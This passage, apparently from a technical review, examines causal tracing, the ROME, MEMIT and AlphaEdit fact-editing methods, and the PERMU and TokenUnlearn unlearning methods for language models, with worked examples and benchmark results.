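When Park and Jo compared facts with similar starting probabilities, the diffusion models still had lower peaks than the autoregressive models, so differences in confidence don't explain the gap. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. The peak stayed in the same region in every third of the facts. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

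Part of the gap could also come from the experimental method. In LLaMA, a restored state at "le" can pick up corrupted information only from the earlier tokens of the name. In LLaDA, it can also pick up corrupted information from the words and masks that follow, which have all attended to the noisy name. That could weaken the effect of restoring the state even if LLaDA normally relied on it as much as LLaMA does.

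The activation-times-gradient score and a knockout test also supported the location in the diffusion models. In the knockout, Park and Jo set the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers to zero at the last subject token. They correlated each method's ranking of the layers with the ranking from causal tracing, so a correlation of 1 means the same order. The correlation for the gradient score was 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream, and for the knockout it was 0.95 and 0.98. Only the gradient score is evidence about the token position, because the knockout tested only the last subject token.

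The same position may also contain different information in the two kinds of model. In LLaMA, the state at "le" can't depend on the question that follows. In LLaDA it can, so the state might already contain "Seattle" as the answer to that question instead of a general description of the tower, and the heatmap would look much the same in either case.

Three more pairs gave nearly the same result. The strongest early MLP effect was at the last subject token in every model except DiffuGPT-m, a 355-million-parameter diffusion model adapted from GPT-2 Medium, where it was at the first subject token. The first subject token is also important in mT5, so reading in both directions may let the peak move within the subject, although it usually doesn't in the larger diffusion models.

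## Editing a fact at the position that tracing finds

If causal tracing shows where GPT-2 XL looks up the Space Needle's city, changing the weights that do the lookup should change the city it gives. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one MLP matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. ROME edits only one fact at a time, and they meant it mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts.

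All token positions share the same weights, so an edit can't target one position directly. ROME uses the last subject token to work out what to write into those weights.

### A key and a value from the last subject token

ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP, called $D_l$ earlier and $W$ here. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a store of keys and values, where multiplying a key vector $k$ by $W$ gives the value $Wk$. In the Space Needle prompt, the key is the vector that the MLP multiplies by $W$ at "le", and the value is what the MLP adds to the hidden state there.

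An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, $k_*$. The researchers run the model on short texts that end with the subject's name, record the key at the last subject token each time, and average the results. The texts have random openings, because the state at "le" also depends on the words before the name.
2. Find a new value, $v_*$. They replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, and adjust $z$ by gradient descent until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. No weights change at this stage.
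3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ when it receives $k_*$, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

In the second step, gradient descent minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's output when $z$ replaces the MLP's output, $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt, and each $x_j$ is a random opening. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second term compares how the model continues $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", with and without the replacement. It discourages values of $z$ that would make the model describe the Space Needle as something other than a tower, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift.

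### The rank-one update

For the third step, let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already stores, and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit, so that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. They then look for the matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible and also satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for this condition gives

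$$\hat W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. The update is therefore

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The added matrix has rank one because every row is a multiple of the same vector, $C^{-1}k_*$. Nobody knows which keys a trained layer stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 key vectors that the model computes while processing Wikipedia. These vectors come from ordinary words as well as names.

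An invented example with two-number vectors shows what $C$ does. The first number in each value measures support for "Seattle" and the second for "Paris". The layer stores five keys. Four of them, including the one for Pike Place Market, are (1, 0), and the fifth is (0, 1), so $C$ is diag(4, 1). The matrix $W$ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it maps the Space Needle's key, (1, 1), to the value (1, 0), or Seattle. The edit should change this value to (0, 1), or Paris.

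The gap between the new and old values is (−1, 1). Since $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1) and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25, $\Lambda$ is (−0.8, 0.8). The edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.2 & -0.8\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.8\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares this result with an update that ignores the old keys by setting $C$ to the identity matrix.

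| Key | Value before | Value after ROME | Value after ignoring $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Fifth stored key (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

Both updates change the Space Needle's location to Paris, but only ROME's keeps Pike Place Market clearly in Seattle, because it puts most of the change in the direction that fewer stored keys use. This changes the fifth key's output more, but the squared changes across all five stored keys total 1.6 with ROME and 2.5 without $C$.

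The edited matrix is also applied at "The", "in" and "of". At each position, it changes the output by $\Lambda$ times the dot product of $C^{-1}k_*$ and the key at that position. The edit works mainly at "le" because the key there is close to $k_*$.

On 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one for almost every original prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the correct object was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP matrix also succeeded on every original prompt, but the figure for neighbours fell to 40.4%.

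An edited fact can combine with other facts stored in the model. After a ROME edit changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. But each edit works in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for a landmark doesn't change the landmark it gives for the city, which takes a separate edit.

### Edits at other positions

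Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL, varying the position from which they took the key. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation to paraphrases and specificity (leaving facts about neighbouring subjects unchanged) both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18. Keys from earlier or later tokens gave poor generalisation, poor specificity or both. When they instead edited attention weights in late layers, the model tended to repeat the new object without generalising the fact.

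"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents the match between its editing results and causal tracing as evidence that tracing finds where the model stores facts, but the result for token positions has a simpler explanation. The key at "Space" would fit the Space Shuttle about as well as the Space Needle, so an edit there would probably affect both. The key at "in" or "of" would depend on the wording of the prompt, and a paraphrase might not produce it. The key at the last subject token has neither problem, so an edit that uses it should generalise well even if the model stored the original fact somewhere else.

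### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME copes badly with many edits in a row. In the mass-editing paper, Meng and colleagues introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It still takes its keys at the last subject token. For each layer, the update is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ contains the new subjects' keys and $R$ contains the changes in value that the layer should make. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force an exact match, so it can trade the new facts off against the old ones. It first finds the hidden state needed at the last layer of the range. It then works upwards from the lowest, and each layer supplies an equal share of whatever change remains. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the edited prompts correctly with MEMIT and 21.0% with repeated ROME edits.

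AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, finds new values in the same way as MEMIT. According to Park and Jo, it differs by restricting the weight change to the null space of the knowledge it should preserve, so preserved keys keep their old values. In the example above, an edit that had to preserve only Pike Place Market's key (1, 0) could depend only on the second number of each key. The Space Needle would still move to Paris, and Pike Place Market's value would stay at exactly (1, 0).

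### Testing whether tracing finds the best layer

ROME's success shows that an edit at a traced location can work, but not that edits work better there than elsewhere. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer are easier to edit at that layer.

They worked mainly with GPT-J and the 652 CounterFact facts that they had traced, all of which the model could already complete correctly. They edited each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default in GPT-J. Their main measure was the rewrite score, which gives the increase in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

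$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

If an edit raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90, for example, the score would be 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. A paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. A neighbourhood score starts at 1 and falls as the edit changes the new object's probability for similar subjects. The tracing experiments restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and measured the effect as a fraction of what the noise had removed. The highest value across token positions was used for each layer.

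At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects there were very slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

The researchers then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

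The 94.7% figure is probably a poor guide to the layers anyone would want to edit. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except 28, the last one. An edit at layer 28 can't affect the answer unless the name ends the prompt, since no later layer uses the result. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly what would result if edits at layer 28 always failed and all the others scored 0.98.

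Scores this close to the maximum elsewhere left little variation for tracing to predict. The paraphrase score is a fairer test because it varies more within each layer. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of its variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The extra 2.4 points may also be of little use for choosing a layer. When Hase and colleagues averaged the three scores, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly worse edits at most layers.

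The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for ZsRE, for tracing with ten-layer windows, and for locating facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

These results concern the choice of layer. The ROME edits always took their key at the last subject token, and the researchers never compared edits at different positions. They repeated the analysis with tracing effects measured only at the last subject token and found no positive correlation with editing success at any layer. That rules out one objection to their method, but it still compares layers and facts at a single position. Overall, the strength of a fact's trace at a layer is almost no help in predicting how well an edit at that layer will work.

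### Making the edit more like the trace

The mismatch may arise because ROME writes a false object into a model given a clean prompt, while causal tracing recovers the true object from a noisy one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing tasks, some closer to tracing. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on how much each weight could change. The last column shows how much better rewrite scores were explained by tracing results and choice of layer together than by choice of layer alone, taking the largest gain across methods.

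| Task | Goal for the Space Needle | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Give "Paris" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give whatever the model gives when the name is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Seattle" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Seattle" more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Give "Seattle" even when the name is noisy | 3.2 points |

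Fact forcing has no practical use, but it is the task most similar to tracing, because both involve restoring the right answer from a noisy name. It is the only task in which Hase and colleagues saw a noticeable positive relationship, and only with fine-tuning. With ROME, tracing added 0.3 points. Even in the best case, always picking an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

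The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising. Tracing added nothing for ROME or MEMIT, even though knowing where the model stores a fact would seem useful for removing it. However, the rewrite score measures only whether the edited model still gives "Seattle". An edit could score well by cancelling the answer in a later layer while leaving the original association in the weights.

### Why a fact can change away from where it is stored

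Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. ROME makes this easy because it finds the new value by gradient descent, which runs the rest of the model at every step and so takes into account what the later layers add. If the MLPs above the edited layer add 3 units of support for Seattle, gradient descent can look for a value that adds 5 for Paris.

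The high scores at layer 25 support this explanation. Only three layers remain after that, and by then attention has probably done most of its reading from the subject's name. The edit still raised the new object's probability almost as far as possible, so it may use a route from the name to the answer that the model hardly uses in normal recall.

Neighbouring layers may also each contribute part of a fact. Each MLP adds its output to the same hidden state, so one layer can supply a change that would normally build up over several. MEMIT relies on this when it divides an edit among six layers. If most facts are spread across nearly all layers, tracing can't separate good places to edit from bad ones.

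But the spread of facts across layers can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If spread were the problem, tracing should have predicted editing success for these facts, but it added only 0.2 points for ROME. Editing five layers to match the five restored in the trace didn't help either.

A hidden state can also carry a fact that its layer does not store. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 8 retrieve "Seattle" and the hidden state at "le" carries it to later layers. Restoring that state after layer 12 brings the answer back even if layer 12's weights have no part in the association. The same can happen when researchers restore MLP outputs, because an MLP may respond to information that earlier layers have already retrieved. Hase and colleagues favour this general interpretation. They think tracing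 shows where hidden states contain the information, which is a different question from where to intervene.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores a fact, in line with Wang and Veitch's results for attention heads.

### Newer evidence on the choice of layer

Researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) describes an editing method that traces 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models and edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. The peak effect can move with further training, as in Qwen3, where it moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

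The peak layer may not be stable across wordings either. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, reports that the peak for the Space Needle moved from layer 18 to layer 14 when "The Space Needle is located in downtown" became "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". For the Eiffel Tower, three wordings gave peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. In the wordings that gave layers 16 and 20, only "The" comes before the name, so a model that processes text from left to right computes identical clean hidden states at the name in both. The difference must come from something else, such as the random noise or how later positions use those states. These are only a few examples, but a single ROME edit has to work for every wording of a fact, and here tracing finds a different peak layer for each.

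*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) accepts the criticism of tracing, cites follow-up work that confirmed it in other models, and proposes using gradients to choose layers.

A comparison on Gemma3, a model that processes images as well as text, is more favourable to tracing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing the traced layers scored higher than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Most of the differences were under half a point, but on a harder test of generalisation the score rose from 70.90 to 75.01. A method that chose layers separately for each input scored higher than tracing on three measures and lower on two. However, the last three layers are a weak baseline, and Hase and colleagues' results suggest comparing traced layers with a fixed choice in the early-to-middle range.

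Park and Jo (2026) compared each layer's average tracing effect with its average editing success at the last subject token. In LLaDA, the two measures ranked the layers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in higher layers where the tracing effect had faded. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who looked at differences between facts. Tracing could identify a good range of layers for a model on average without helping to choose a layer for a particular fact. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them directly.

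### The case for the last subject token

Defenders of tracing can reply that its most useful finding was the token position, and Hase and colleagues largely agree. They credit tracing with revealing the role of early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, and note that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. For instance, it could test whether edits to "Mitsubishi Electric" work better with a key taken at "Mitsubishi", where the trace finds the decisive effect.

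*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applied tracing to a broader kind of knowledge, rules expressed as formulas, descriptions and worked instances. The effects of all three forms also peaked at the last subject token in GPT-J, two Qwen models and LLaMA-3-8B. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and instances in layers 13 to 15. The paper's method then edits different layers for different forms.

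Park and Jo traced several token positions and also edited facts at them. In LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token, fairly well at the first, and much less well after the subject. The paired autoregressive models showed similar trends. The table gives the percentage of edited prompts for which each of three other diffusion models produced the new object.

| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject | Final input position |
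|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 68% | 95% | 41% | 52% |
| DiffuLLaMA | 65% | 96% | 33% | 0% |
| DiffuGPT-m | 62% | 91% | 65% | 25% |

These results are good evidence for editing at the last subject token, but weaker evidence for finding the position by tracing. DiffuGPT-m was the only model where the trace disagreed with the usual rule of editing at the last subject token, because its trace peaked at the first subject token. Following the trace would have given a success rate of 62%, compared with 91% for the usual rule. Park and Jo had chosen the layers by testing edits at the last subject token, which may have put the other positions at a disadvantage.

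The simpler explanation for ROME's position test doesn't fully account for these results. In a diffusion model, the first token of the name can attend to the rest of it, so its key could in principle identify the Space Needle too. Edits at the first token worked more often than not, but edits at the last token did clearly better. In models adapted from autoregressive ones, such as DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT-m, this advantage could be left over from their earlier training. That can't explain it in LLaDA, which was trained from scratch.

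Editing at the right position doesn't guarantee success. Park and Jo's version of MEMIT succeeded for 92% of facts in LLaDA when the new object was a single token, but for only 27% when it was four tokens long. In LLaMA-3-8B, the success rate fell only from 98% to 89%. Park and Jo had optimised the new value only for LLaDA's first step, when the whole answer is still masked. When they also optimised it for partly filled answers, success on four-token objects rose to 73%, with the same layers and token position.

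## Removing facts by perturbing the most sensitive tokens

ROME gives the model a new object to produce, but unlearning has no replacement object, so PERMU gets its target from a corrupted run like the one in causal tracing. When noise hides the name "The Space Needle", the model can't retrieve the city, so its predictions depend mostly on grammar and context. Wang and colleagues train the model to make similar predictions when the question has no noise.

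### Turning noise into a training target

The 2026 version of PERMU follows five steps for each question and answer:

1. Calculate the Model Sensitivity Metric for each token and select the 40% with the highest scores.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of those tokens.
3. Run the model on the clean text $x$ and the noisy text $x'$. At each position in the answer, record the probability of every possible next token $y$ in both runs.
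4. Subtract a fraction $C$ of the clean probabilities from the corrupted ones to get a target: $t(y) = p(y \mid x') - C\,p(y \mid x)$.
5. Train the model so that its own probabilities $q(y)$ move towards the target, by minimising the loss below.

$$L = -\sum_{i}\sum_{y} t_i(y)\,\log q_i(y)$$

Here $i$ runs over the positions in the answer. The main experiments use $C = 0.1$ and also train the model on retained questions in the ordinary way, with equal weight.

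The subtraction is easiest to see with a vocabulary of only four words. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Word | Clean run | Corrupted run | Target with $C = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.040 |
| Paris | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.148 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| a | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.297 |

Subtracting a tenth of the clean probabilities barely changes the values for three of the words but makes the value for "Seattle" negative. This happens to any word whose probability falls to less than a tenth of its clean value, which is probably common for correct answers. In Wang and colleagues' example, noise lowers the probability of "soccer" as Lionel Messi's sport from 0.83 to less than 0.01, so its target is about −0.08.

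A probability can't be negative, and the paper doesn't explain what happens to these values. One option is to set them to zero and rescale the rest. In the example, "Paris", "the" and "a" would become 0.157, 0.527 and 0.316. Training would then push "Seattle" down less and less as its probability approached zero.

Another option is to leave the negative values in. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's logit is

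$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = (1 - C)\,q(y) - t(y)$$

For "Seattle", the slope is $0.9\,q + 0.04$. It is still 0.04 when the probability has almost reached zero, so training keeps lowering the logit and the loss has no minimum. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, has the same problem.

The corrupted run is also only a rough substitute for a model that never learned the fact. Such a model would probably still name some sport, whereas in the Messi illustration the corrupted run's most probable next word after "He plays" is "the", with probability 0.57.

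### Measuring what the model forgot

Wang and colleagues compare PERMU with 15 other methods. Nine of them are variants of three basic approaches, each used alone or with one of two kinds of training on retained data. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer, negative preference optimisation does this more gradually, and a method based on direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to give answers such as "I don't know".

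Three more methods use an extra model trained on the forget set. Task vectors subtract the change in that model's weights, while Who's Harry Potter and ULD (unlearning from logit difference) use its output probabilities. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs hidden states. The last two methods do not change the weights. One tells the model to act as if it had never known the subject, and the other, ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), detects questions about the forgotten material and corrupts their embeddings before the model processes them.

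Not every method appears in every test. The TOFU comparison omits RMU, and the Harry Potter and ZsRE comparisons also omit ECO.

The main measures, usually reported on a scale of 0 to 100, are:

- **ROUGE** (specifically ROUGE-L recall) is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order.
- **Answer probability** is $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$, adjusted for its number of tokens $|a|$.
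- **Truth ratio** is the average adjusted probability of several wrong answers, divided by that of a reworded correct answer. If these are 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. It rises towards 1 as the model stops preferring the correct answer.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It replaces the truth ratio on Harry Potter and ZsRE.
- **Model utility** is the harmonic mean of the scores on retained questions, real authors and world facts.
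- **Forget–retain trade-off** is model utility divided by the average of ROUGE and answer probability (or F1) on the forgotten questions.

An answer probability score of 18 on a 20-token answer means that the model would produce that exact wording about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, not 18% of the time.

The score also depends on the words around the fact. Suppose a ten-token answer contains nine ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and one factual token with a probability of 0.001. Its score is $0.9^{0.9} \times 0.001^{0.1} = 0.46$, even though the model has nearly lost the fact. The comparison with the retain model therefore matters more than the score.

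On TOFU, the researchers tested reworded versions of the questions that the model was supposed to forget. The table gives answer probabilities for LLaMA2-7B.

| Share of TOFU forgotten | Retain model | PERMU | Lowest score among other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 authors) | 15.48 | 17.91 | 24.79 (ECO) |
| 5% (10 authors) | 12.29 | 31.63 | 36.87 (ECO) |
| 10% (20 authors) | 12.10 | 40.91 | 41.18 (ULD) |

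PERMU came close to the retain model when removing two authors but remained far from it when removing 20, and its advantage over ULD had almost disappeared at 20. The researchers adjusted learning rates to keep model utility comparable, and PERMU's utility stayed between 63.5 and 64.4 in all three settings. The difficulty of removing more authors may therefore have shown up as weaker forgetting instead of lower utility.

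The ROUGE results look very different. With 20 authors, PERMU scored 33.56, close to the retain model's 34.48, which suggests complete success. DPO scored even lower, at 30.50, although its answer probability was 68.51. The reply "I don't know" shares few words with the correct answer, but a model that gives this reply may still assign the correct answer a high probability.

The paper's largest claimed improvement on these questions, 40.73%, comes from comparing PERMU's score of 31.63 in the 5% setting with 53.37 for Who's Harry Potter. But compared with ECO, the strongest alternative in that setting, the reduction is about 14%.

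The forget–retain trade-off has a different weakness, since it gives higher scores for forgetting beyond the retain model's level. With two authors, PERMU scored 2.85 and the retain model scored 2.32.

PERMU was further from the retain model on Harry Potter. On reworded questions, LLaMA2-7B's answer probability was 54.30 after PERMU, compared with 63.06 after the next-best method and 19.58 for the retain model. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, PERMU's ROUGE score was 80.24, slightly better than the best alternative's 81.04, but most of the answers' wording remained intact.

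### Which tokens need noise

The fast variant of PERMU adds noise only to the subject's tokens, as the 2025 version did, and gets the same scores. Comparing it with the main 2026 method shows how much the choice of tokens matters. The table gives answer probabilities on reworded questions.

| Test | Model | Top 40% by sensitivity | All subject tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1% forgotten | LLaMA2-7B | 17.91 | 14.75 |
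| TOFU, 5% forgotten | LLaMA2-7B | 31.63 | 30.14 |
| TOFU, 10% forgotten | LLaMA2-7B | 40.91 | 37.99 |
| Harry Potter | Phi-1.3B | 29.22 | 31.24 |
| Harry Potter | LLaMA2-7B | 54.30 | 56.59 |

On TOFU, adding noise to the subject's name worked slightly better than adding it to the most sensitive tokens. Using the broader set of sensitive tokens helped on Harry Potter, perhaps because the subject's name is often not the only clue to the answer there.

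In their 2025 tests, Wang and colleagues also tried adding noise to only one of the subjects in each Harry Potter question. If a question mentions Harry, Hermione and Neville, for example, this variant perturbs just one of the three names. It worked about as well in Phi-1.3B, with an answer probability of 36.49 instead of 35.75. The difference was larger in LLaMA2-7B, at 61.77 compared with 56.36. The larger model may be better at working out the answer from the names left unchanged.

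In Phi-1.3B, the 2026 version varied the share of tokens that receive noise. The probabilities in the next table are for the original questions.

| Share perturbed | TOFU answer probability | TOFU utility | Harry Potter answer probability | Harry Potter utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.96 | 51.71 | 39.47 | 62.65 |
| 40% | 30.58 | 51.21 | 31.41 | 62.10 |
| 100% | 27.84 | 50.24 | 25.35 | 61.53 |

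Adding noise to every token produced the strongest forgetting and lowered utility by only 1 to 1.5 points. Scores fell further on retained questions from the same dataset. On Harry Potter, for instance, ROUGE for those questions fell from 80.64 to 74.42 as the share of tokens given noise rose from 10% to 100%. Wang and colleagues chose 40% as a compromise.

These results are weak evidence that the sensitivity scores find the right tokens. The paper doesn't compare the top 40% with a random 40%, which would often include part of the name. Any noise that reliably stops the model from giving the answer might work nearly as well.

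The type of noise matters too. When LLaMA2-7B had to forget 1% of TOFU, replacing embedding noise with spelling errors (letters added, deleted or changed in the subject's name) lowered answer probability on the original questions from 16.29 to 4.64. But spelling errors did worse than embedding noise when Phi-1.3B had to forget 5% of TOFU. Answer probability rose from 25.17 to 36.76, and ROUGE on retained questions fell from 67.97 to 42.37.

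The fraction $C$ has the largest effect. The next results are for the fast variant in Phi-1.3B, with 1% of TOFU to forget.

| $C$ | Answer probability | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.45 | 50.50 |
| 0.1 | 27.11 | 50.14 |
| 0.2 | 13.66 | 47.73 |
| 0.3 | 2.84 | 39.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 31.85 |

The forget–retain trade-off score is highest at $C = 0.4$, where the model has lost more than a third of its utility. Wang and colleagues sensibly used $C = 0.1$ instead.

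It's puzzling that $C$ matters this much. The published algorithm seems to calculate both distributions from the model during training. If so, $q(y)$ equals $p(y \mid x)$ at each step, and the slope of the loss becomes

$$(1-C)\,p(y \mid x) - \big(p(y \mid x') - C\,p(y \mid x)\big) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')$$

If the target is treated as a constant within each step, $C$ cancels out. The actual procedure must therefore differ. It may calculate the targets once before training, set negative values to zero, or subtract logits instead of probabilities. The paper's wording sometimes suggests logits.

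### Forgetting that depends on the name

A model trained on noisy names might lose the connection between a particular name and a particular answer without losing the fact itself. ZsRE tests this with related questions. If the forgotten fact is that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, the related questions might:

- reverse the relation and ask who William's father is
- use an alias and ask about the son of Charles Philip Arthur George
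- add another step and ask when Charles's son has his birthday, which the paper calls one-hop reasoning.

In Phi-1.3B, the answer probabilities for these questions stayed high:

| Related question | Retain model | PERMU | Lowest score among other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | 17.04 | 55.34 | 54.75 (ULD) |
| Alias | 17.04 | 75.29 | 48.81 (instruction only) |
| One-hop reasoning | 19.10 | 68.05 | 67.71 (ULD) |

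The alias result is the clearest sign that forgetting depends on the tokens in the name. An alias refers to the same person with different tokens, so a model can learn to stop answering questions about "Prince Charles" and still answer them when they use the alias. With the fast variant, answer probability in the alias set was 45.62 on the original questions and 79.62 on the alias questions. In LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 52.35 and 82.52.

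The name alone can't explain the one-hop result, because the one-hop questions still contain it. PERMU trains the model on a particular question and answer, and a question about a birthday needs a different answer. The forgetting seems to depend on the combination of name and question, rather than extending to everything the model associates with the name.

A less interesting explanation is that the models may have memorised the one-hop answers directly. The researchers fine-tuned them on ZsRE before unlearning, and several methods left one-hop probabilities above 90, which a model with 1.3 billion parameters probably couldn't reach by combining two facts. If the answers were memorised, removing the original fact need not affect them.

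The related questions have problems. In one published example, the fact to forget is who Maria Luisa of Spain's husband was, but the "reversed" question asks about Robert Delaunay's wife. The retain model's scores for reversed and alias questions are also identical on every measure, which suggests a copying error. The general pattern is probably right, but the exact distances from the retain model are less reliable.

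A separate TOFU experiment tested whether PERMU could remove some facts about an author and keep others. For each of five authors, Phi-1.3B had to forget ten answers and keep ten. After PERMU, the answers it was meant to forget still had a probability of 81.07, compared with 93.41 for the retained ones. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that PERMU avoids over-forgetting, but it looks more like a failure to forget. Training on the retained questions reinforces the model's use of the same names that training with noise makes it ignore, so the two goals may largely cancel out. No other method did much better, and the lowest probability any method reached on the answers to be forgotten was 80.39.

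Some answers from models unlearned with PERMU suggest that the training damages how they process the name in the question. When asked about the fictitious author Kalkidan Abera, one model began its answer with "Kalkulus Aberdeen", even though it only had to copy the name from the question. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation produced similar errors with other names, so noise isn't the only possible cause. But we would expect such errors if the model had learned to process the name as though it were noisy.

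### Weighting the tokens of the answer

PERMU chooses which input tokens to perturb. Other methods choose which answer tokens the model should unlearn, so that it forgets "Seattle" but not words such as "is" and "in".

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, score each answer token by masking the nouns in the question. If $q$ is the question, $\tilde q$ the masked question and $a_i$ the answer token at position $i$, the score is

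$$\Delta_i = \big|\log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}) - \log P(a_i \mid \tilde q, a_{<i})\big|$$

where $a_{<i}$ means the answer tokens before position $i$. Suppose the answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" begins "In Seattle". If masking the nouns lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.01, that token scores 4.5. If the probability of "In" falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, it scores 0.05.

Wu and Zhou also measure the model's uncertainty at each position with entropy, which is higher when several tokens are plausible. They scale both scores from 0 to 1, then weight the masking score by 0.7 and entropy by 0.3. Their method, TokenUnlearn, either trains only on the top 20% of answer tokens (hard selection) or gives every token a weight that rises with its score (soft weighting).

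The masking score may pick the wrong tokens when the answer repeats the subject's name, as TOFU answers often do. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the name has already appeared in the answer by the time the model predicts "Seattle". Masking the name in the question would therefore affect the prediction of "Seattle" much less than that of "Space", which the model can no longer copy from the question. Much of the training might therefore target the name instead of the fact. Entropy could reduce this problem, but a model that knows a fact well usually predicts it with low entropy.

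Wu and Zhou applied TokenUnlearn to four existing methods, including weighted gradient ascent, which weights each token according to the model's confidence. The next table shows the results for hard selection in Llama-2-7B, with 10% of TOFU as the data to be forgotten. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete exactly from the shortest possible opening. It should be high for retained answers and low for forgotten ones.

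| Method | Tokens trained on | Retained answers | Forgotten answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All | 0.418 | 0.163 | 0.507 |
| | Top 20% | 0.630 | 0.072 | 0.571 |
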